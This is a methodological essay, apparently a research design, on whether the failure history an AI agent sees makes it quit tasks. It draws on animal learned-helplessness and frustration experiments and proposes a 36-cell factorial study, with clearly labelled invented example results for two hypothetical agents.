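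Maier and Seligman reversed the account in 2016. They now think that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself, through serotonin neurons in the brainstem (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023, *From helplessness to controllability*). An animal with control learns that it has control, and this learning suppresses the passivity. The behavior of the three groups of dogs fits both accounts, and only later work on rats' brains favored the newer one. Comparing quitting rates in three groups of agents may likewise fail to identify the mechanism.

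Russell Church objected in 1964 that the yoked design is biased even when control makes no difference. *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons* (Cormier, 1974) tested this objection in rabbits. One rabbit could avoid a shock by blinking in time, and its yoked partner received a shock whenever the first rabbit did.

Suppose that half the rabbits need 10 shocks before they blink reliably and half need 30, and that control has no effect. Every rabbit with control learns, because the shocks continue until it does. But a slow learner yoked to a fast one receives only 10 shocks and doesn't learn. This happens in a quarter of random pairs, so only 75% of the yoked rabbits learn. Testing more pairs would measure the 25-point gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it. After three experiments with 228 subjects, Cormier concluded that this kind of bias caused the difference in eyelid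 conditioning between rabbits with control and yoked rabbits.

Unlike in this example, each yoked dog in the 1967 experiment received the average shock durations of the whole escape group, not those of one partner. Seligman and Maier also dropped two dogs from the escape group because they never learned to press the panel. An agent study should keep the runs that never gain control, because discarding them would mean comparing a selected group with an unselected one.

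### Yoked copies of one language model

Copies of a language model start out identical, so an experimenter can't accidentally pair a fast learner with a slow one. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) used pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. During training, each copy played a game in which it chose between A and B twice. One copy received a reward 90% of the time when it chose B and then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Both copies also received a small penalty for choosing B first, which represented the effort of pressing the panel.

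After 64 training updates, Schulz trained both copies in each pair on a similar game with new answer symbols and measured how quickly they improved. The copies with control improved more in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 points, where 100 points is one full reward. Both kinds of copy performed equally well after 16 updates on the new game, so control affected how fast they learned but not their final performance.

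Either control had helped one copy or the lack of it had harmed the other. To find out which, Schulz added reference copies that had learned from no rewards in the first game. In this comparison, copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. Yoked copies gained 0.56 points more, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.50, so there was little sign of harm. The effect was mostly a benefit of control. (The yoked copies did still control the cost, and they learned to avoid it, so the 0.56 points may combine a small harm with a small benefit.)

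Practice could explain much of that benefit. The copies with control chose the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while their twins chose it in 634. Schulz also trained more copies to imitate the answers of the copies with control, without receiving the rewards, and these imitators gained 3.35 points over the reference copies.

A second experiment removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance. Both copies trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. That copy learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 percentage points. This result is stronger because the copies differed only in which answers earned rewards.

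The effect is in the trained weights, because Schulz cleared the prompt before the new task and neither copy could read anything about its earlier rewards. In an ordinary session, by contrast, an agent's weights stay fixed and its failures appear in the transcript. For that reason, and because the copies had no way to quit, the experiment is not evidence that a transcript full of failures makes an agent quit.

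The design is still useful for studying agents. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) criticizes an earlier study that called agents helpless when they stopped acting while surrounded by punishing outcomes. That study compared them with agents that were built differently, but it needed to compare them with identical agents trained without those outcomes.

### Replaying one agent's results to another

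The harness can yoke two copies of an agent within a session by grading one copy's answers and sending the same verdicts to the other. If both copies trust the verdicts, they have equal evidence about how hard the tasks are, so they should quit equally often if they are updating sensibly about difficulty.

Many of the verdicts the second copy receives will be false. If each copy answers 40% of questions correctly, independently of the other, then 40% of the failure messages the second copy receives will follow correct answers. An agent that checks its work may notice these errors and decide that the grader is broken. It would then have a good reason to stop, whatever it believed about its own ability.

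Tasks whose answers the agent can't check, such as guessing an arbitrary hidden rule, avoid visible contradictions. But an agent may still notice that its choices don't affect the verdicts, which makes effort pointless. We should therefore expect an agent that reasons well about control to quit more in the yoked copy. A replay can show that control matters, but not that anything besides inference is involved.

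Church's bias can also return, because the copies stop being identical once they sample different actions. If one copy finds a good plan and the other a poor one, the timing of the outcomes suits the first plan, just as the number of shocks suited the rabbit with control. Schulz argues that random draws favor neither copy. This argument is more convincing for a two-step game than for a long coding task, where an early choice can affect everything after it. Giving both copies the same prewritten attempts, as in Schulz's second experiment, prevents this bias.

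### Failures by another agent or during an outage

The experimenter can instead keep the same failed attempts and change which agent they are attributed to. One group of agents is told that four failures are its own, and another is told that the same four came from a different agent with equal ability and the same tools. Both groups should estimate a 10% chance of success. If agents quit more often when told the failures are their own, their beliefs about the task are unlikely to be the reason.

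This is probably the most direct test of whether failure matters to the agent beyond its information, but it depends on the description of the other agent. If the agent assumes that the other was weaker, it should be more hopeful about its own chances (36% in the table) and quit less often. The description should therefore state that the other agent is the same model with the same instructions. Xiao and Yu's relabeled searches came close to this test and made no detectable difference, but they measured switching strategy, not quitting. (The placebo in *Feedback That Backfires* changed which call had failed, not who had made it.)

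Failures during an outage are uninformative, because an attempt made while the test server is down will fail whether or not the task is solvable. Once the server is back, a sensible agent should treat the task as if it had not yet tried it. If agents quit as often after four outages as after four genuine failures, they are not distinguishing uninformative failures from informative ones.

The agent has to know that the outage is over, since a server that is still down is a good reason to stop. Even then, after four outages in a row, the agent might reasonably expect a fifth. The harness could weaken that expectation by moving the agent to a different server. It should also create a real outage instead of just reporting one, so that the logs and files match the message.

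### Certified solvability

An agent that has been told a task has a solution can still sensibly conclude from its failures that it is unlikely to succeed, because the solution may be one that this agent will never find. If "solvable" in the worked example means "solvable by this agent", four failures still lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, even when a solution certainly exists. A useful certificate has to describe the agent's own chances, for example by stating that copies with the same tools solved the task in half of their attempts.

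It would be unreasonable for an agent to trust this certificate completely. If it did, it should consider four failures bad luck and still expect a 50% chance of success on the next attempt. Suppose instead that the agent starts out 99% sure that the certificate is true and thinks the task is hopeless if it is false. After four failures, it should still be 86% sure. After eight, it should be only 28% sure, because eight failures in a row would happen once in 256 times if the certificate were true.

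Harder tasks solve most of this problem. If copies of the agent succeed in 10% of attempts, eight failures in a row are unsurprising, and the agent should still be about 98% sure that the certificate is true. Its estimated chance of success on the next attempt therefore stays near 10%. That may be low enough to justify quitting, but it gives the agent almost no reason to quit more often after eight failures than after two. The certificate should also be true, unlike the assurance that Soligo and colleagues gave with their impossible puzzles.

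A single success by another copy of the agent under the same conditions proves that a task is solvable, but it is harder to prove that one is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* removed the tools that all successful runs by three models had in common. People checked a sample of 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that about 94% were infeasible.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks built on a hidden formal model. The model defines what every action requires and changes, so the researchers could determine whether any plan would reach the goal. The four language models they tested recognized unsolvable tasks in under 10% of episodes, and wrongly called a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440.

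Those agents were clearly too slow to declare a task impossible, so their judgment might have improved if failures had made them do so more often. The study can't show whether failures have that effect. Some of its systems wrote a complete plan without acting. For the others, a single disallowed action ended the episode, so failures of that kind could not accumulate. A persistence study could keep the formal model and let agents continue after a failed action.

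### A second route after an outside failure

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) let agents continue after a failure and guaranteed that the task remained solvable. The agents answered database questions by searching a library of 4,450 functions. Each question had at least two solutions that used different functions. When an agent first tried a function from one of the solutions, the harness disabled that function and returned a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

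The failure was outside the agent's control and ruled out only one route, so a sensible agent should have looked for another. But accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. Three other models, all now old, lost between 39% and 45% of their original accuracy.

Most of these losses seem to come from the difficulty of finding the second route, so they don't show that the agents gave up. In 53% to 66% of the unsuccessful runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen 2.5 was given only the three relevant functions and didn't need to search, disabling one reduced its accuracy only slightly.

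The experiment also lacks a condition in which the first function is missing from the start. An agent probably begins with the route it finds easiest, so its accuracy would fall without that route even if it never saw an error. An experimenter could remove the function from the library before the run and compare the results. If agents do worse when they see the error than when the function was never there, experiencing the failure has an effect beyond the loss of the route.

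Wang and colleagues also made the questions impossible by leaving only irrelevant functions in the library. Llama 3.3 gave up before running out of turns much more often than Qwen 2.5, which usually kept going. Continuing was the wrong choice here, so Qwen's persistence on the solvable questions, where it was the right choice, may not reflect any judgment about its chances. A study needs both solvable and impossible versions of the questions to tell well-judged persistence from persistence regardless of the evidence. It should also record whether agents knew that a second route existed, since an agent that didn't know could reasonably stop sooner.

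### Frustration in the double runway

Failure can also increase effort. Amsel (1991), in *The Origin of the “Frustration Effect”*, recalls a 1952 experiment with Jacqueline Roussel. Hungry rats ran down a runway to a box of food and then down a second runway to another. Once the rats had learned to expect food in both boxes, Amsel and Roussel left the first one empty on a random half of the trials. The rats ran down the second runway faster when the first box had been empty, which Amsel attributed to frustration.

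In 1959, Allan Wagner tested whether food had slowed the rats down by making them less hungry, rather than the empty box speeding them up. He included a group that never received food in the first box. According to Staddon (1970), in *Temporal Effects of Reinforcement*, rats that found food there on half of their trials ran faster after an empty box than the never-rewarded rats did. Neither group had just eaten, so hunger is unlikely to explain the difference. Neutral turns in an agent's history serve the same purpose as the never-rewarded group.

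Other results suggest that the rats' expectations matter. Bower (1962), in *The Influence of Graded Reductions in Reward and Prior Frustrating Events*, trained rats to expect eight pellets. They ran 26% faster than usual after finding none, and sped up less after finding one, four or six. Papini and Ramallo (1990), in *Primary Frustration in the Red Opossum (Lutreolina crassicaudata)*, withheld food from four opossums at several stages of training. The animals ran back faster in the tenth and twentieth sessions but not in the second, when they presumably did not yet expect food.

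Neither result proves that frustration is the cause. Bower points out that excitement from expecting food might last longer when the food does not come. Staddon doubts that the never-rewarded rats are a fair comparison, because they run more slowly even in the first runway. Also, if animals tend to pause after whatever stands out most in the first box, the other rats would pause after food, and rats that never found any would pause after the box itself. So Wagner's control makes hunger an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out every way that reward could slow a rat down.

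The double runway is a good model for testing agents because an empty first box didn't predict an empty second one. An experimenter could give agents pairs of unrelated tasks, each with its own grader, and measure how many attempts they make at the second task of the last pair. One group would hear that it had succeeded on the first task of every pair except the last, when it would hear that it had failed. A second group would fail every first task, and a third would receive only neutral acknowledgements.

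If the tasks are unrelated, a sensible agent should work equally hard on the second task in all three groups. More effort after an unexpected failure would resemble the rats' faster running. But if the agent thinks its total score matters, it has good reason to make up for the failure, so the instructions should specify that each task counts separately. An agent that has always succeeded may also suspect after a failure that something in the environment has changed.

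### A new task after unrelated failures

A new task can also show whether failure makes agents quit sooner. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) ran a similar test on people, giving some participants unsolvable problems and others an unpleasant tone they could not stop. Both groups then did worse at two tasks they could have succeeded at, escaping noise and solving anagrams.

For agents, the first task might be a series of number puzzles and the second repairing a program. The experimenter would compare how many agents quit before repairing the program after failing, succeeding or receiving neutral acknowledgements on the puzzles. The transcript of the puzzles has to stay in the context, since a reset would delete the record of the failures.

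The failures should come from answers that are actually wrong. If the harness marks correct answers wrong, the agent learns that the grader is unreliable and may sensibly expect its repaired program to be rejected too. It may also expect this after correct verdicts if the grader appears to reject everything, so the second task should have a different grader. Copies of the agent that repair the program can show that it is repairable.

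A sensible agent may still carry over some doubt. Failing eight puzzles is weak evidence that the agent is less capable than it thought, or that whoever set the tasks tends to set impossible ones. The experimenter can measure this doubt by asking separate copies of the agent, just before the program task, how likely they are to succeed. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) similarly separates belief from action. It uses a read-only probe to measure what the agent believes about a task, and scores separately whether the agent acts or abstains.

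If agents with eight failures put their chances at 30%, the experimenter can give agents with no failures a program that copies of the agent actually repair in 30% of attempts, and tell them that rate. If both groups then quit equally often, that would suggest that failure increases quitting by lowering the agent's estimate of its chances. If the agents with failures quit more often even though both groups state the same chances, something besides the estimate is probably contributing. An agent's stated probability may not be the one that guides its actions, though, so the experimenter should first check that quitting falls when agents have good reason to expect success.

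## Combining the controls in one experiment

Testing the controls one at a time would miss causes that matter only together. For example, a long context might make agents quit only if they have also failed often. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of dependence in tests of 432 configurations of a coding agent on scientific tasks. Extra time helped mainly when the agent also had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. A factorial experiment can detect such dependence because it tests every combination of the chosen factors. The experiment described here fixes the number of past turns at 12 and varies the failure count, the context length, the wording and the form of the history.

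### Sixty programs and 36 cells

Each of the 60 tasks is a small program with 13 broken functions that don't depend on one another. The agent receives an injected history of 12 turns. In each turn it submits a repair to one function and gets a response. The harness then presents the thirteenth function, and the agent can attempt it or end the session with a quit action.

The submissions come from the model under test, and the experimenter picks functions that the model repairs in some attempts but not in others. All 12 submissions in the history are wrong. The experimenter tells the model in the instructions that the grader reports on some submissions immediately, whether or not they are correct, and on the rest at the end. The grader reports immediately on 0, 4 or 8 of the 12, and the others get a neutral acknowledgement. Every message is true, and the code, files and turns stay the same,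 so only the number of reported failures changes.

| Factor | Levels | How the experimenter sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0, 4 or 8 | The four failed turns are among the eight, and the twelfth turn is always neutral |
| Context length | 8,000 or 32,000 tokens | The longer version has 2,400 tokens of neutral filler in each of the first ten turns |
| Wording | Status code, neutral or harsh | The style applies to all 12 responses |
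| History form | Verbatim code or descriptions | The form applies to all 12 submissions, with neutral text making up the difference in length |

These factors give 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations, or cells. With five runs of each of the 60 tasks in every cell, the experiment has 10,800 runs. The histories average 20,000 tokens, so they total about 216 million tokens. The cells should run in random order so that a change in a commercial model during the study doesn't affect some cells more than others.

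The change in wording has to apply to the neutral turns as well as the failure messages. A harsh acknowledgement could be "Received. You took long enough." If only the failure messages were harsh, histories with more failures would also contain more harsh messages. Similarly, descriptions replace all 12 submissions, not just those reported as failed, so that the number of descriptions doesn't increase with the number of failures.

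The descriptions should stay in the same turns as the code they replace. Woo and colleagues found that Llama models had severe trouble stopping when the harness removed a failed exchange and put a note about it elsewhere in the conversation. Keeping the exchange and adding the same note in a new user turn avoided the problem. So changing the form of a history can affect quitting for reasons other than copying.

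Twelve writers could each supply five sets of messages in each style, so that every task has its own set for all three failure counts.

An additional arm tests the effect of success. Its history contains 12 correct submissions, and the grader reports that eight of them are correct. Correct code might affect quitting even without a grade, so the experiment also needs a second arm as a baseline, with the same 12 submissions and only neutral acknowledgements. At 300 runs each, the two arms add 600. If eight reported successes raised quitting as much as eight reported failures do, agents would probably be reacting to grading in general.

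### Checks before the main runs

The experimenter first gives separate copies of the model a form like the one used to check reworded feedback, with an added question about how many failures the grader reported. If the copies often miscount the failures at 32,000 tokens, a weaker failure effect at that length may only mean that agents lost count. The experimenter uses the answers to correct the materials and does not discard confused runs afterwards, because discarding them could remove more runs from one cell than from another.

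Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the agent's environment also needs checking. They saved the state of a benchmark whose tools fail at random, restored it several times and compared the copies with the original run. With matching random seeds, the copies agreed with one another in all 24 states tested. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved state left out the current position in the random number sequence that decides which calls fail. Saving that position as well removed every difference.

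In a study of persistence, the same mistake could expose agents to tool failures that are not part of the design. To detect it, researchers have to compare the restored copies with an uninterrupted run. Comparing the copies with one another would not reveal it, and neither would comparing final scores, which matched in every case.

The harness should record quitting from the quit action itself, so that no other model has to judge what the agent meant. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark's average score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Switching strategy is a useful second outcome, but identifying it will probably require judges. If all 12 earlier repairs were small edits, for example, rewriting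 the thirteenth function from scratch would count as a switch. Several judge models should score these cases, and people should check a sample. Only agents that continue can switch, so the study should report switches both as a share of all runs and as a share of continuing runs.

### Why 300 runs count as about 100

Each cell has 300 runs, but five runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. If an agent quits a program on the first run, it is more likely than average to quit on the second. The usual correction, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to safety tests, divides the number of runs by the design effect:

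design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 300 runs carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. (Kaur points out that the result is an approximation and not a true sample size.)

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each GAIA question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. Those figures are for accuracy, so a pilot should estimate the correlation for quitting.

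More runs per task would add little. With 60 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, five runs per task give as much information as 100 independent runs, compared with 60 for one run per task, and adding more runs can never raise that figure above 120. Running 300 tasks once each would be much better, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for any fixed number of runs, but it would require 300 suitable programs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common rule that standard errors adjusted for clustering need about 50 clusters. The clusters here are tasks, so 60 is close to the minimum.

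The figure of 100 applies to the quitting rate in a single cell, but it is too pessimistic for a difference between cells, because every task appears in all of them. *Who Gets Named* (2026) has the same structure, with 120 prompts answered 20 times each. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers counted as 407 independent answers for comparisons between prompts. The clustering made comparisons between models more precise, because all the models had answered the same prompts.

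Suppose agents quit in about 20% of runs. The standard error of one cell's quitting rate is then 4.0 points, and the standard error of the difference between two cells would be 5.7 points if they used different tasks. Because the cells use the same tasks, a task that agents readily abandon raises the rate in both cells, and this increase cancels out of the difference. The standard error of the difference is then 2.3 points if failure has the same effect on every task, and 2.6 points if the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks.

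### Estimating the failure slope

The 36 cells consist of 12 settings, each with its own combination of length, wording and history form, at three failure counts. The analysis fits a line through the three failure counts in each setting. If s is the setting, i the task, F the failure count and p the probability of quitting, the model is

log[p/(1 − p)] = a(s) + b(s) × F/4 + u(i) + v(i) × F/4

The term a(s) is the log-odds of quitting with no reported failures, and b(s) is the failure slope, the change in log-odds for every four failures. The term u(i) lets the tendency to quit vary by task, and v(i) lets the effect of failure vary by task. Leaving out v(i) would fix the failure effect at the same value for every task and make the slope look more certain than it is.

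Comparing slopes shows whether the factors interact. If the average slope is steeper in the six settings with 32,000 tokens than in the six with 8,000, failures have a larger effect in the longer context. Under the assumptions above, this comparison has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points. With three failure counts, the study can also check whether the log-odds change linearly with the number of failures. If the first four failures change the log-odds much more than the next four, the study should report the two steps separately.

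A bootstrap gives intervals that don't depend on the model's assumptions about how tasks vary. Each repetition draws 60 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all 180 runs of each task drawn, and estimates the slopes again. The spread of the estimates over several thousand repetitions shows their uncertainty. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) used this method on 36 tasks and kept all of a task's conditions together. It also resampled the six simulated worlds the tasks came from as a check. A persistence study could resample the 12 writers, each with all five of their tasks, although 12 is too few for a precise interval.

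### When a slope counts as zero

With thousands of runs, an ordinary significance test can detect an effect too small to matter. The equivalence test already used for neutral filler is a better choice here too. With a margin of 5 points, fixed in advance, for the difference in quitting between 0 and 8 failures, the 90% confidence interval leads to one of three conclusions:

- The effect is negligible if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.
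- The effect is large enough to matter if the whole interval lies above +5 or below −5. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls this a minimum-effect test.
- Otherwise, the result is unresolved.

Unresolved results are common. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which tests a benchmark of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user) for confounds, confirmed only one null result, within 4.5 points on 196 items. It called another result unresolved because its smaller set of items left a margin of 15.2 points. When Jain and Vedam compared restarting an agent with letting it continue, none of their 103 comparisons showed clearly which was better.

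This experiment can establish a null result for the average over all 12 settings, but probably not for any single setting. If failure has no effect on average but its effect varies between tasks by 10 points, the average over the 12 settings has a 93% chance of passing the equivalence test, while a single setting has only a 19% chance. A flat slope under harsh wording alone is therefore not enough to claim that failure has no effect under that wording.

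The study can also report the narrowest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did with more than 11,000 pairs of trials. If the average effect is 0.4 points with a standard error of 1.45, that margin is 0.4 + 1.645 × 1.45, or 2.8 points. A reader who thinks a 3-point effect matters can then see that the data rule it out.

### Agents that never quit and agents that always do

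Detecting a rise in quitting from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 independent runs in each cell. If an agent already quits 95% of the time without any failures, its quitting rate has almost no room to rise. Researchers should use a pilot to find tasks and instructions that produce a quitting rate of 10% to 20% with no reported failures.

The right tasks will differ between agents. In *Reveree* (2026), a reverse engineering benchmark, OpenAI's Codex gave up in 98% of its failed runs, while Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet used up their budgets in 85% and 95% of theirs. The experimenter can adjust the tasks or instructions for each model, as long as each model's tasks and instructions stay the same in all 36 cells. The models' failure slopes are then still informative, but their baseline quitting rates are not comparable.

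Reasoning can shift the baseline too. In the search experiment by Zhang and colleagues, when the search tool was broken, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 11% of questions if it didn't reason first and on 97% if it did. A comparison between reasoning modes should use tasks on which the agent sometimes quits in both modes.

A result from one model may not hold for others. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, an earlier version of the marshmallow study, reported that hiding other agents' choices cut the odds of taking the early reward by 22% across 19,200 runs. The larger study by Bogdanov and colleagues, with eight models, found a 1% difference that was not statistically significant. Researchers should report each model's slope separately. Even a panel of 11 to 20 models is too small for reliable conclusions about models in general, according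 to *GYROval*, because tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12% with that many models.

### Follow-ups and live runs

The smaller follow-ups use neutral wording and verbatim code. Most need 600 runs.

- **Stated budget.** The harness tells agents at both lengths that 168,000 tokens remain. Because this needs 0 and 8 failures at each length, it takes 1,200 runs. Repeating it with a larger budget would show whether quitting depends on the limit. When Zhang and colleagues doubled a stated budget from 8 actions to 16, agents based on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth.
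- **Clean restart.** Half the runs start on the thirteenth function with no transcript and the original files. The other half also have no transcript but keep the 12 wrong repairs.
- **Matched summaries.** A template replaces the transcript and reports 0 or 8 failures in the same number of tokens.
- **Certified solvability.** The harness truthfully states how often copies of the agent repaired the thirteenth function.
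- **New task.** After 0 or 8 reported failures, the agent moves to an unrelated, solvable task with a different grader. The transcript stays in its context.

The study also needs about 300 live runs, in which the agent works through the programs itself and receives real feedback. The fitted model can predict the quitting rate for each failure count and context length in these runs. If agents in live runs quit much more often than predicted, the injected histories probably lack something important, such as the agent's own commentary.

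The study, including the success arm and its baseline, takes 15,300 runs per model. Testing three models with and without reasoning would take 91,800 runs.

### What each rival cause predicts

| Rival cause | Control | Result if this cause explains the quitting | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks and early quitting | The same tasks in every cell, with assigned histories | Quitting rises in live runs but not across the cells | Agents may never reach some of these histories by themselves |
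| Context length | Each failure count at two lengths | Quitting depends on length but not on failure count | Filler may do more than add length |
| Number of turns | 12 past turns in every cell | Quitting is flat across failure counts | Failure may matter more in longer sessions |
| Perceived budget | No counters, and a follow-up that states the same space at both lengths | Any effect of length shrinks when the harness states the space | The model may trust its own estimate instead |
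| Tone | Three wordings, applied to every turn | Quitting depends on wording, and rises with failures under harsh wording at most | All the wordings carry the same bad news |
| Copying of failed code | The same code at every failure count, with descriptions in half the cells | Quitting does not rise when descriptions replace the code | A description can still convey the idea behind a failed attempt |
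| Loss of encouragement | Neutral turns, and an arm with successes | Quitting falls after successes but does not rise after failures | Agents may take a neutral response as bad news |
| Damaged files | The same files in every cell, and a clean restart | Quitting is higher with the wrong repairs than with the original files | Notes in the files may reveal earlier failures |
| Other text in the transcript | Summaries that differ only in the failure count | Quitting does not rise with the count in the summary | The summary leaves out the agent's commentary |
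| Sensible doubt about the next function | Certified solvability | Quitting does not rise when the agent knows its chances | The agent may not believe the certificate |
| Doubt about this program or grader | A new task with a new grader | Quitting does not rise on the new task | The agent may think less of its own ability |

The 36 cells include the controls for length, turns, tone and copying, so the experiment applies them together. Most of the follow-ups use only one setting, so if certified solvability reduces the failure effect at 8,000 tokens, it may not do so at 32,000.

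### Two invented agents

The quitting rates below are invented to show how to read the results. A dash means the study did not test that failure count.

| Condition | Agent A: 0 failures | 4 | 8 | Agent B: 0 failures | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live runs, growing from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 10% | 17% | 25% | 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 8,000 tokens, neutral, verbatim | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 18% | 29% |
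| 32,000 tokens, neutral, verbatim | 25% | 26% | 25% | 13% | 22% | 34% |
| 8,000 tokens, status code, verbatim | 9% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| 8,000 tokens, harsh, verbatim | 12% | 11% | 12% | 14% | 23% | 35% |
| 8,000 tokens, neutral, descriptions | 10% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 16% | 25% |
| 32,000 tokens, remaining space stated | 12% | – | 12% | 11% | – | 31% |
| Matched summary | 10% | – | 10% | 10% | – | 26% |
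| Certified solvability | 9% | – | 9% | 9% | – | 21% |
| New task | 8% | – | 8% | 8% | – | 19% |

In live runs, both agents quit more often as failures accumulate, but only Agent B is reacting to failure.

Once length is fixed, the number of failures has no noticeable effect on how often Agent A quits. It quits in about 10% of runs at 8,000 tokens and 25% at 32,000, whatever the failure count. If the settings not shown look similar, the average difference in quit rate between 0 and 8 failures is about 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 2.8. This interval is within the 5-point margin, so the effect counts as negligible. The extra quitting at 32,000 tokens is probably a response to apparently running out of room, because the rate at that length is only 12% when the harness states the same remaining space at both lengths.

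Agent B still quits more often after failures when context length and prompt wording are held fixed. At 8,000 tokens with neutral wording and verbatim code, its quitting rate is 19 percentage points higher after eight failures than after none, and its odds of quitting are 3.7 times as high. The increase is 21 points at 32,000 tokens, 18 with status codes and 21 with harsh wording. It falls to 15 points when descriptions replace the code, so seeing the failed code may add a little to the effect.

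Suppose Agent B quits in 8% of runs after eight reported successes, and in 9% when the same correct code goes ungraded. Then grading itself does not make it quit, and the loss of encouragement can explain very little of the 19-point rise. If it also quits in 7% of runs after a clean restart and in 8% when the wrong repairs are still in the files, damaged files are not an important cause either.

Certifying that the task is solvable reduces Agent B's rise from 19 points to 12, which suggests that about 7 points come from Agent B sensibly estimating its chances. On the new task, the rise is 11 points. With a standard error of about 2.6, the 90% intervals are roughly 8 to 16 points for certified solvability and 7 to 15 for the new task. Both intervals lie above the 5-point margin, so both rises are large enough to matter.

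### The pattern that survives every control

The evidence that failure history itself affects persistence is strongest if all of these hold:

- Quitting or switching changes with the failure count when length, turns and remaining budget are fixed.
- The change appears under every wording, and it remains when descriptions replace the failed code.
- Neither the success arm nor the neutral turns can account for it.
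- It also appears on a new task that the agent is able to solve.

The change can go in either direction, so an agent that consistently quits less often after eight failures than after none would also fit the pattern.

A search of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that crosses failure count, context length, wording and history form with quitting as the outcome. The marshmallow study by Bogdanov and colleagues is similar to such an experiment in size and analysis, but none of its agents failed at anything. It crossed the agents' assigned personas with whether they could see one another's choices and whether they had to question themselves before acting. The personas had large effects. An agent told it was a child had 8.65 times the odds of taking the early reward as one told it was an adult.

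Zhang and colleagues come closer, because they compare stopping at the same step and so control for the number of turns. Without that control, an analysis can be badly misleading. When they simulated an agent whose stopping depended only on the step number, it appeared to be up to 50 percentage points more likely to stop after four or five failures than after one or two. With the step held fixed, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model whose stopping partly followed the failures. It answered 12 percentage points more often when the search tool had failed from the start than when it had failed only from the third result. However, stopping in this study meant answering the question rather than quitting the task.
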